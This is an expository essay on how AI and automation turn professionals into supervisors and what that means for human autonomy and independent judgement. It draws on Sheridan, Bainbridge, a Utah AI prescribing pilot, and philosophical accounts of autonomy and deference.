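# Human autonomy as a regulatory concern for AI: supervision, independent judgement and safeguards

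## How automation turns operators into supervisors

Automation is the use of machines to do tasks that people would otherwise do. The people who did those tasks often keep their jobs. Pilots stay in the cockpit after the autopilot takes over the flying, and caseworkers stay on after software starts to score benefit claims. But their role changes from doing the work to watching a machine do it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

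Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers and psychologists have studied how automation turns operators into supervisors, mostly in factories, power stations and aircraft. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the same change to hospitals, banks and offices, where the work consists largely of judgement. The change in these workplaces concerns legislators because it may affect human autonomy, which is a person's capacity to make decisions and act on values that are their own. Someone who spends years approving a machine's conclusions may gradually lose the ability to reach a conclusion without it. The European Union has legislated for human oversight of AI in sensitive uses, which means that people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. Whether such oversight can work depends a good deal on how supervising a machine affects the supervisor.

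### From manual to supervisory control

Under manual control, a person carries out the task, making each decision and getting feedback from each action. A driver who turns the wheel too far feels the car swing and corrects it within a second. Under supervisory control, a machine carries out the task while a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes when needed.

In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Sheridan breaks the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. On an airliner, planning means choosing the route and altitude, and programming means entering them into the flight computer. The crew then monitors the instruments. If the aircraft keeps climbing when it should level off, the crew must diagnose the cause and may have to intervene by taking back the controls. Afterwards the pilots have learned a little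 more about how the equipment behaves, and they set it up differently next time.

Monitoring takes up most of a supervisor's time. Diagnosis and intervention are rarely needed, but when they are, the most is at stake. A supervisor who seldom has to diagnose anything also has little experience to learn from. Sheridan's concerns went beyond performance. His list of the ways automation can alienate people includes misplaced trust, the abandonment of responsibility, a "sense of enslavement" and deskilling. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work that would exercise it.

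Computers began to play a part in people's decisions before the recent attention to AI. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers began with displays and controls, then modelled the human operator as one part of a closed loop of communication, decision and control, and by the last phase were using computers to aid operators' decisions or carry them out. Decision support usually means a system that gives information, a score or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision.

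### Levels, stages and the loop

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles, introduced what became the standard scale of automation, with ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic control. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its own program selects the event as worth reporting. At level 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone.

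For a supervisor, the most important changes come at levels 6 and 7. Up to level 5, the system waits for a person to act. At level 6 it proceeds unless a person objects, so the action goes ahead if the supervisor is not paying attention. From level 7, the supervisor can no longer prevent a particular action and can only repair its effects.

A single number can't fully describe how automated a task is, because parts of the task can be automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A recruitment system might collect and rank applications with no human help, while a manager picks the interviewees and writes the letters. The manager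 formally makes the decision, but much of the judgement went into the ranking, and a rule that requires a human signature at the end of the process would not affect that ranking.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted such a model because automation, they wrote, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They therefore proposed to assess a design first by its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the engineer David Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match what researchers observe in real settings. The levels and stages are therefore safer to use for describing an arrangement than for predicting how people will behave in it.

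Policy documents mostly use looser terms borrowed from control engineering. A person is "in the loop" if each decision requires their action before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches the system as it proceeds and can step in. A person "in command" decides whether, when and how to use the system, and can withdraw it. These terms describe a person's role in relation to the system but don't specify how much thinking that person does. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, whose company Doctronic runs an AI system for renewing prescriptions, acknowledged that there were still "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work."

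### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of what goes wrong is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). It discusses process plants such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect.

Her argument begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and tries to design the operator out. The designer automates the tasks he or she knows how to automate and leaves the operator with the rest, whether or not people are good at them. The designer may also have given little thought to supporting the operator in these tasks. Typically the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

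Taking over requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. Bainbridge described how experienced operators move a process smoothly from one steady level to another with few actions, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. If the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the situation calls for more skill than usual.

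Knowledge decays in a similar way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. Classroom teaching cannot replace this practice, because without it learners have no framework for what they are taught. Bainbridge concluded that the first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who rely on skills they acquired before the automation came, and that their successors will not have had that apprenticeship. An automated plant can therefore look well supervised for years after it has stopped giving new operators the practice they would need to supervise it well.

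Even a skilled supervisor lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators keep in mind predictions and half-made decisions about what the plant will do next, which take time to form. Bainbridge noted that they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act suddenly has had no time to prepare in this way and acts on minimal information.

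Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She calls this "impossible", a strong word for what is really a decline in the rate at which people notice things. But even a decline is serious in a plant where one missed signal can be disastrous. An automatic alarm can help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

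Bainbridge's last and most general argument is that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly. The owners installed it because it decides faster than the operator, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. At most, the operator can ask whether a decision looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see by what standard the operator is to accept or reject them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the job is miserable, since it is boring but carries great responsibility, and the operator has no chance to acquire the qualities that the responsibility demands. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

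Bainbridge assembled this case from existing studies and did not test it as a whole. Some experimental evidence supports her. *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch's 2017 tribute that borrows her title, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. Bainbridge herself also reported mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better overall performance when people managed a single loop, but the autopilot did better in a busy cockpit simulator, so automation can help a supervisor who has too much to do. She also granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. This matters for AI because much of the work it now does doesn't have to be finished within seconds.

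Strauch, a retired accident investigator from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems she described remained unresolved more than three decades later. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, attribute these problems to a deeper habit of treating people as components that vary too much. They argue that this variability keeps badly anticipated situations from ending in disaster. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which software that pilots did not know about could push the nose down. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training, and so denied them the chance to prepare for what happened in two fatal accidents.

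### A prescribing pilot in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in the US state of Utah in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne. The announcement set out three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Over the three stages, the physician's role moves across most of Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale.

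Adults who use a Utah medical company's AI prescription service pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The company says in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) that within 10 to 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. It can select only from preapproved topical treatments. To allow this, the state has suspended some of its ordinary rules for twelve months under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which expressly does not endorse the technology.

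| Stage | What the physician does | What the physician sees | What the physician practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves or rejects each prescription before the patient gets it | Every case, with a proposed treatment already attached | Assessing a treatment, but not devising one |
| Up to 500 patients | Reviews each case after the system has issued the prescription | Every case, after the fact | Auditing, and changing a treatment that may have begun |
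| After that | Checks a sample, along with every escalation and side effect | A fraction of the ordinary cases and all of the known troublesome ones | Occasional auditing, and care for patients the system could not help |

Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each of the first prescriptions, daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly check of a sample in the last. The company's own post, which ABC News quotes, describes two physicians independently approving each of the first prescriptions, then a review of every case at least weekly, and finally a review of a 10% sample each month. In both accounts, the physician is in the loop for the first hundred patients, but afterwards cannot stop a particular prescription and can only follow it up once the system has issued it. The term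 "on the loop" does not fit the sampling stage very well either, since nobody watches most of the cases as they happen. Before the acne pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen had objected to such designs in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

To move from one stage to the next, the company needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events, and 95% agreement between the system and the physicians. At exactly 95%, physicians would disagree with 50 prescriptions in every 1,000. A random 10% sample would contain about five of those 50, and a physician would see the other 45 only if the patient complained or the system referred the case. This may be tolerable for acne creams, but it would be harder to accept for a drug with dangerous side effects.

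Agreement is also hard to interpret. A physician who sees the proposed treatment first may come to favour it, a tendency known as automation bias, so a high rate of agreement is weaker evidence of the system's quality than it appears. Physicians disagree with one another, too. In Doctronic's separate pilot for prescription renewals, reviewing physicians agreed with the system's recommendation to renew 91% of the time, Fierce Healthcare reported. When the first physician withheld agreement and asked for more information, a second usually thought the request unnecessary. So some of the 9% reflects reviewers' caution, which an agreement rate alone cannot distinguish from the system's mistakes.

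Several of Bainbridge's points apply to the Utah pilot. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, clinicians see only patients whose treatment is not working or who need more than a topical medicine. The company presents this as a benefit because dermatologists can then spend their time on melanoma, and it may well be one. But clinicians also learn from routine cases what ordinary acne looks like and how it responds to treatment, and a doctor who sees only the difficult cases has less to compare them with. If this arrangement spread from acne to much of primary care, later physicians would be auditing decisions they had rarely made themselves.

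Other points carry over less well. A physician reviewing an acne prescription has time to think and can contact the patient, rather than having to take over within seconds. The physicians presumably also treat patients outside the pilot, which keeps their skills in use. Mackworth's half-hour limit concerns continuous watching, whereas a reviewer working through a queue has something to do for each case. Reviewers could still get bored when 95 or more of every 100 cases need no change.

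The state office that runs the programme is also a supervisor, one step further from the work. It depends on the company for information, receiving monthly reports on matters such as the number of patients served and the outcomes observed. The Utah Department of Commerce sets out the same staged reduction in physician review, with different numbers from Nolla's, for Legion, a company whose system handles prescription renewals. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 in retrospect, with agreement above 98% and then 99%, before moving to monthly random sampling.

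### What is different about AI

The computers in Bainbridge's control rooms followed written rules. An operator could not check them fast enough, but an engineer could in principle later compare what the machine did with what the rules required. An AI system that classifies photographs of skin, ranks job applicants or drafts legal arguments has learned its behaviour from data, and there is no written rule for much of what it does. Its output must often be checked against the judgement of competent people instead. When that judgement declines, people become less able to do the work themselves and also less able to tell whether the system is right.

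AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little instruction along the way, now also take on tasks that would occupy a skilled person for a day or more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour. Although the horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, it gives an idea of how much work can accumulate between human checks.

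Delegating long tasks to AI agents makes it even harder for supervisors to keep track of the work. Someone who hands over a day's work and gets back a finished product took no part in the hundreds of small choices inside it. Bainbridge thought that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Unlike the process computers of 1983, agents can record and explain their steps in ordinary language, but reading the record takes time, and saving time was usually the reason for using the agent.

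### Whose autonomy is at stake

Most research on supervisory control concerns trained operators. With AI, at least three kinds of people have something to lose, and it is not the same for all of them.

Supervising professionals, such as physicians, loan officers and pilots, answer for what an automated system does. They risk losing their skills and the practical freedom to disagree with the system. That freedom may depend as much on their employer's targets as on their own courage.

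Ordinary users take a system's advice on their own decisions, such as those about money, health or a letter to a landlord. They have no training in supervision, and nobody else checks their decisions. Bainbridge was writing about plant operators, but her remark that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent" applies to these users with little change.

Affected people are those, such as job applicants or benefit claimants, whose cases others decide with the help of AI. They may never see the system, and it does not weaken their own skill in judging, but they depend on the decision-maker to exercise real judgement. If the official who signs a refusal has only glanced at a score, the claimant has had no chance to persuade anyone.

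One person can occupy more than one of these positions. The acne patient in Utah chooses to use the app and is also the person whose treatment it selects. The system may well give that patient more choices, since the alternative can be a long wait for a dermatologist or no treatment. A physician who insisted on examining every case from scratch would preserve a professional skill partly to the patient's detriment.

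## What human autonomy and independent judgement mean

Whether the acne patient in Utah gains or loses autonomy depends partly on what the word means. The app gives the patient a new option and a shorter wait. But the patient doesn't help choose the cream and probably couldn't explain why the system chose it. Philosophers disagree about how much each of these facts matters, and policymakers use the word without resolving this disagreement.

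### Self-government and its two conditions

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law, and most simply means self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy often include conditions of competence and authenticity. Competence means having the skills of understanding, reasoning and self-control needed to decide well by one's own standards. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own rather than the product of illegitimate influence.

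A person can meet one condition without the other. Someone in a panic may have settled values but be unable to work out which choice serves them. A cult member may plan capably but act on values that a manipulative leader instilled. AI could affect either condition. A user loses competence if a budgeting app does so much that they stop understanding their own finances. If the app steers the user towards its sponsor's products until the user comes to want them, it undermines authenticity.

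The encyclopedia also distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which entitles them to run their own lives, from an ideal of autonomy that few people, if any, reach. Someone who asks a chatbot about nearly everything still has basic autonomy and should not be treated as a child. The concern about AI is mostly that people will move further from the ideal.

### What makes a decision one's own

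In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant urged people to use their own understanding without another's guidance. He complained of how convenient it was to have a book that understands for you, a pastor who serves as your conscience and a physician who decides your diet. In Kant's moral theory, autonomy has the narrower meaning of imposing the moral law on oneself through reason. Its opposite is heteronomy, or rule by something other than oneself. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) explain in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that heteronomy includes both blind obedience to authority without a view of one's own and acting on a whim without asking whether one ought to. By this standard, someone who follows good advice unthinkingly is not acting autonomously, even if everything turns out well.

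Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked instead at how people relate to their own motives. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt argued that people act freely when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by and endorse it wholeheartedly. He was writing about freedom of the will, but others adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

Critics objected that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. It could mean merely admitting that one has the desire, which an addict can do, or it could mean approving of it, which would be too strict because the traits people dislike in themselves are often fully their own. Critics also objected that the requirement leads to a regress. A manipulator may have shaped the approval as well as the desire, so the approval would need its own approval, and so on without end. Partly in response, according to the Stanford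 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin dropped the requirement of identification and asked only that a person be able to ask whether they identify with their desires.

A person can have excellent judgement and authentic values but no worthwhile options. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped for life in a pit with enough food, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) summarises Raz's view that autonomous people partly create their own moral world, and that they need informed, uncoerced choices among diverse and valuable options. A hundred near-identical recommendations would not be diverse enough to meet this condition.

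On relational accounts, which feminist philosophers did much to develop, autonomy depends on other people. Children learn to govern themselves because others treat them as able to learn. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that adults who keep hearing that people like them cannot decide may come to believe it. Some philosophers consider social support a cause of autonomy, while others consider respect from others part of autonomy itself. The second view is harder to defend. If autonomy required a particular social position, a person who chose a life of obedience, say in a strict religious order, could not be autonomous, however carefully they had thought about it. But even if social support is only a cause of autonomy, it matters at work, where a junior physician may not dare to contradict an AI system unless senior colleagues would back them.

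These accounts lead to different verdicts on the acne patient. A Kantian would object that the patient never forms a view about the treatment. A follower of Dworkin would be satisfied if the patient could reflect on whether they want to leave such decisions to software. On Raz's account, the additional option matters, particularly for someone who cannot get an appointment.

### How policy documents use the word

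Policy documents rarely specify which account of autonomy they rely on. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) compared several and found that some left the term undefined, while others used it in different senses. The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote of preventing unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote of a "capacity for human determination". Other documents called for control over AI systems and knowledge about them, or for the protection of people's power to decide.

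Prunkl sorted these demands into authenticity and agency. Authenticity covers the worries about manipulation and deception. Agency covers the worries about control, and means being able to act on one's beliefs and values, with meaningful options to choose from. The two also need different remedies. A rule against manipulative political advertising would not help a passenger who wants to override a driverless car's route, and who would need an override button instead.

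More recent documents still treat several ideas as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists *loss of human agency and autonomy* as a single risk. Its description covers people delegating key decisions, losing control, feeling disempowered and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". These need not occur together, since people can feel powerless while their skills are intact or lose skills and still feel content.

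*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research written for governments, describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that involves both authenticity and agency. Agency means the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, because people need understanding to endorse their reasons knowingly, and planning and self-control to act on them. Prunkl, one of the report's lead writers, had earlier listed the loss of competence only as a threat to agency. The newer account seems better, because someone who cannot follow an argument is also less able to notice manipulation. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings between people and AI, which makes effects on it hard to measure.

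In *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, Alfrink (2025) objects that discussions of AI focus too much on individuals. People's ability to govern themselves also depends on institutions and social norms, and ideas of autonomy vary with context. For example, an assessment of a worker's capacities would not show whether their employer punishes disagreement.

### Autonomy in one field of skill

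People can have autonomy in some parts of life and lack it in others. An addicted smoker may be unable to control that habit and still run the rest of their life well. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies this idea to skilled work, defining domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a particular realm of skill or expertise. It has the same two components. A radiologist needs the competence to make informed judgements about scans and authentic values within the field, such as a considered view of how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer. The radiologist could lose either and still be fully capable of raising children or choosing a pension.

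Buijsman and colleagues do not think every such loss is a problem. People do less mental arithmetic now that they have calculators, and can pursue larger goals as a result. A programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone may not have lost anything important if they produce better code with an assistant. They consider the loss more serious when it affects decision-making or control over one's values.

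The programmer's loss would matter more, however, if the job were now mainly to review an AI agent's code, because judging code draws on the ability to write it.

### Freedom, authority, accuracy and the feeling of control

Autonomy is easy to confuse with freedom from interference, which concerns whether anyone or anything stops a person from acting. Autonomy also concerns where the person's wishes come from. A shopper whom nobody obstructs may be acting on a wish that an advertiser planted. Prisoners may hold values that are entirely their own, even though they are confined. The two concepts overlap in accounts such as Raz's, which also require that a person have real options to choose from.

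Formal authority to decide is also different from autonomy, because a person can have the authority to disagree with a system and strong reasons not to. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether patients who request opioid painkillers may be addicted. Doctors still decide what to prescribe, but those who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence or even being prosecuted.

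Being right does not make a person autonomous. Someone who obeyed an infallible adviser in everything would make no mistakes but would have very little control over their own life. Respect for autonomy means allowing adults to make some mistakes, because stepping in against their will implies that they cannot judge their own good. Accuracy still matters, since a person who constantly misjudges what will serve their aims lacks competence.

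Finally, people can feel in control when they aren't. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* recounts an experiment at Lund University in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then handed them the other one. Most did not notice, and explained a choice they had not made. The choice was trivial, and people would presumably notice a switch in a more important one. Still, the result suggests that asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to measure autonomy. A "confirm" button, for example, may make users feel more in control without improving their understanding.

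### Independent judgement in five cases

Independent judgement is the part of autonomy most directly at stake when people work with AI. It means forming a view from the evidence and reasons, being able to assess advice against that view, and being free to act on it. It doesn't require working alone. Help can make a person's judgement more independent, as when a judge reads both sides' arguments or a patient gets a second opinion.

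People can use a calculator without giving up independent judgement. Someone who enters 4,817 times 36 forms no view of the answer beforehand, but they chose which numbers to multiply and why, and would notice if the screen showed 17,000 instead of about 173,000. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), it is legitimate to rely on a tool in this way when people sufficiently understand what it does and what it cannot do. The example suggests that independent judgement should concern the decision as a whole, such as whether a customer can afford a loan, rather than every step towards it.

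Drivers using satellite navigation in their home town can compare the suggested route with what they know about the roads. In an unfamiliar city, they have no view of their own and will catch only gross errors, such as an instruction to drive into a river. They have given up independent judgement about the route, but they still chose the destination, and they soon find out whether they are getting there. This arrangement suits most people. It is worse for a delivery driver whose employer penalises every departure from the suggested route, because that driver may see a better way and not be free to take it.

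A doctor has to trust a laboratory to measure the potassium in a patient's blood, but treats the result as one piece of evidence alongside the patient's history and symptoms. The doctor also knows some of the ways the test can go wrong. For example, the potassium reading will be too high if red cells burst in the sample, so a surprisingly high result in a healthy-looking patient is a reason to repeat the test. The doctor is exercising all three parts of independent judgement. This would be harder if the laboratory sent back a recommended treatment, because it would already have weighed the evidence.

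A judge who sees a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending is less able than the doctor to assess it, because judges rarely find out whether a particular score was wrong, and never do if they detain the defendant. They may also not know which facts went into the score or for which defendants it is least reliable. A judge whose own impression differs from the score then has little basis for deciding which to believe. The score also doesn't settle how much risk justifies detaining someone, which is a question of law and values. Even a judge who is legally free to disregard the score may still worry about press coverage if a high-scoring defendant commits a crime after release.

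The last case is a user who asks a chatbot how to vote. The user can check and weigh an answer about what each party proposes on housing. But if the user just asks for a name and votes for it, the user has formed no view, even though nobody has interfered. Greater accuracy would not make this like using a calculator, because the right vote depends partly on what the user values, and there is no record of past correct answers to show that the chatbot is the better judge of how that user should vote. A chatbot might help by drawing out the user's priorities and matching them to party programmes, provided the user can see and challenge the matching.

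### The argument that deference reduces autonomy

The case against deferring to AI is often put as a general unease about dependence. It is more useful as a series of premises:

1. People govern themselves in a domain only if they can tell, reasonably well, whether their decisions there serve their own values.
2. People who defer to an AI system put its output in place of their own assessment of the reasons.
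3. Whether their decisions serve their values then depends on the system being right and on its output reflecting those values.
4. Users often cannot tell when an output is wrong or reflects other values.
5. So people who defer to AI often cannot tell whether their decisions serve their values, and govern themselves less in that domain.

The first premise follows from the competence condition, and the third follows from the second. The second premise is true only of complete deference. It does not apply to someone who treats a recommendation as one consideration among several, as the doctor treats the blood test.

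Buijsman and colleagues provide most of the support for the fourth premise. They argue that skilled use of a tool includes noticing when it has stopped working properly and switching from fluent use to critical attention. Radiologists, for example, learn to recognise when a patient has failed to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan. Most AI systems give no comparable signs of failure. Small changes to an input can make a system produce an absurd answer with high confidence, and the user sees the same kind of output as before. Without such signs, people's feelings of certainty and doubt no longer match how well they are doing.

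Deferring to AI also deprives people of the practice that keeps them competent, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Experiments can test which skills decline and how quickly.

But the conclusion does not follow from the fourth premise. A user who doesn't know which outputs are wrong might still know that very few are, and so know something about whether following the system serves their values.

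### Deferring as an exercise of autonomy

Raz's theory of authority uses this gap. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued that it could not be, because authority necessarily conflicts with the duty to be morally autonomous. Raz answers with the "service conception", on which an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it.

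The theory sets two main conditions for an authority to be legitimate. Under the normal justification thesis, people must be likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the independence condition, acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. The dependence thesis adds that the authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects. If all this holds, a directive replaces the reasons it was meant to take into account, rather than being weighed alongside them.

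*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who cares little about inflatable toys but wants the club to run well has good reason to let the board decide, since it is better placed to manage the marina. If the member did care, and deciding about such things was an important exercise of their autonomy, the independence condition might not be met.

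Raz denied that following such an authority means giving up one's reason. In a passage that Kirby quotes, he wrote that people keep their "ultimate self-reliance" because their own judgement leads them to recognise the authority, just as it leads them to take advice or rely on a technical device.

Raz wrote about commands, which create duties, whereas an AI system's recommendation normally creates none. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended his reasoning to belief, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a version for AI. According to this argument, if a system reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to reach the truth by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two will make you less accurate.

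Simple arithmetic illustrates this point. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 950 of 1,000 cases and a physician does so in 800, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 230 cases, and the system will be right in 190 of them. A physician who always follows the system gets 950 right. One who sides with their own view in a random half of the disagreements gets 875 right, so 75 more patients get a wrong answer because the physician acted independently.

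In the other 40 disagreements, the physician is right and the system is wrong. A physician who overrode the system in exactly those cases would get 990 right. Overriding the system is better than always deferring to it only if more than half of the overrides are correct, so the physician needs some sign of error besides the disagreement itself.

Accuracy alone does not satisfy Raz's other conditions. A shopping assistant may accurately predict what a customer will buy and still choose its suggestions to increase the seller's profit, which violates the dependence thesis. The question of how to vote probably fails the independence condition, since deciding for oneself is much of the point of having a vote.

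### Knowing when to defer

The main reply is that people can defer autonomously only if they can tell when a source is reliable. Someone who obeys a reliable source by luck or out of fear has not used judgement in choosing it. Raz himself wrote that people subject to an authority must be able to know that it is legitimate. Kirby points out that other parts of Raz's work do not fit this requirement, but that without it Raz could not claim that authority preserves self-reliance.

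Placani doubts that people can often have such knowledge. They may only be able to act as if an authority were legitimate, without good grounds to believe it is. They may also have no common measure for comparing a better outcome with the value of deciding for themselves. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, adds that even a successful defence of authority does not remove the tension with autonomy, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. This seems true of AI as well, since the physician who always follows the system has used their own judgement in choosing to trust it but no longer diagnoses patients independently.

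Users do not need technical knowledge to have good reason to trust an AI system, just as patients do not need medical training to trust a surgeon. Patients rely on licences, second opinions and the likelihood that others would have noticed a fraud. Independent tests of an AI system could serve the same purpose if they covered cases like the user's. A general reputation for cleverness is weaker evidence, because a system may excel at one task and do badly at another that looks similar.

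Lange proposes that people defer to a system of proven reliability unless they have one of four reasons not to: the question lies outside the field in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. The fourth reason can apply to NarxCare, which screens a patient's whole history of medicine purchases, including any painkillers bought for a pet. A doctor who learns that the painkillers were for a pet knows something that the system's prediction did not take into account.

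Lange presents this as an alternative to replacing one's own reasons, but in the ordinary case, when none of the four applies, the user defers. The proposal is best understood as conditional deference, and someone has to notice when the conditions fail. Lange expects this to keep experts engaged and so protect their skills. It might, but a rule about when people ought to think again cannot ensure that they will. A doctor has to know the field fairly well to recognise that a relevant fact is missing, and long deference may erode that knowledge.

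Lange thought few AI systems yet met the standard for such trust. Greater capability alone is not enough to meet it, because the standard includes accuracy, continuing checks of reliability, and ways for users to detect problems.

### What delegation gains and costs

Delegation can increase a person's autonomy overall. It frees time and attention for things they care about more. It gives people who cannot afford a lawyer or find a dermatologist some of what those experts provide, and AI systems can make medical and scientific topics easier to understand. Raz thought that one way to exercise autonomy wisely is to recognise that in some matters it is best to follow someone else. People can also delegate to protect themselves from their own weaknesses, for example by asking an app to block gambling sites.

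The costs are harder to see at the time of the choice. Besides losing skills, people may come to depend on a system that its provider later changes, so their original reasons for trusting it may no longer hold. If the outputs carry values that users do not share, users may absorb them without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues think this damage is harder to repair than a lost skill.

The balance also depends on whose decision it is. Raz's argument can justify people in following a source on matters that are theirs to settle, but it is less helpful to a supervisor who has to check that source. A benefits official might have excellent grounds for trusting a system, and might decide more cases correctly by signing whatever it recommends. The official's deference could be fully autonomous, but if the system failed to record a claimant's circumstances, the claimant would have nobody to notice the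 mistake.

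## Why supervisors come to over-rely on automated advice

Officials are more likely to begin with careful checks and relax them over months of finding little wrong than to decide to sign whatever a system recommends. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or checking it less than its reliability warrants. People can therefore over-rely on a system long before they miss a mistake.

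### Complacency, automation bias and anchoring

Suppose benefits officers review a system's estimates of claimants' monthly incomes, and one estimate is too high. An officer who approves it without opening the file shows automation complacency, which means checking too little. Another officer might open the file, find a payslip that contradicts the estimate, and conclude that the system must have data on some other income. This officer shows automation bias, which means discounting evidence against the system's output.

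An officer can also go wrong while trying to be critical. The payslips alone might suggest an income of £1,200, but an officer who has already seen the system's figure of £1,800 may adjust it down only to £1,500. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they see.

More time might help an officer who isn't opening the files, but not one who reads the payslips and explains them away. Still, each of these habits can lead to the same wrong approval, and researchers distinguish between them in different ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats anchoring as one facet of automation bias.

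Researchers also divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a nurse might miss a falling oxygen reading on the screen because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor follows a system's advice to prescribe penicillin to a patient whose notes record an allergy to it. Experienced people make such errors too. When researchers gave pilots a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine, all of them did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only reduce its power to idle.

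### Early experiments with simulated flight

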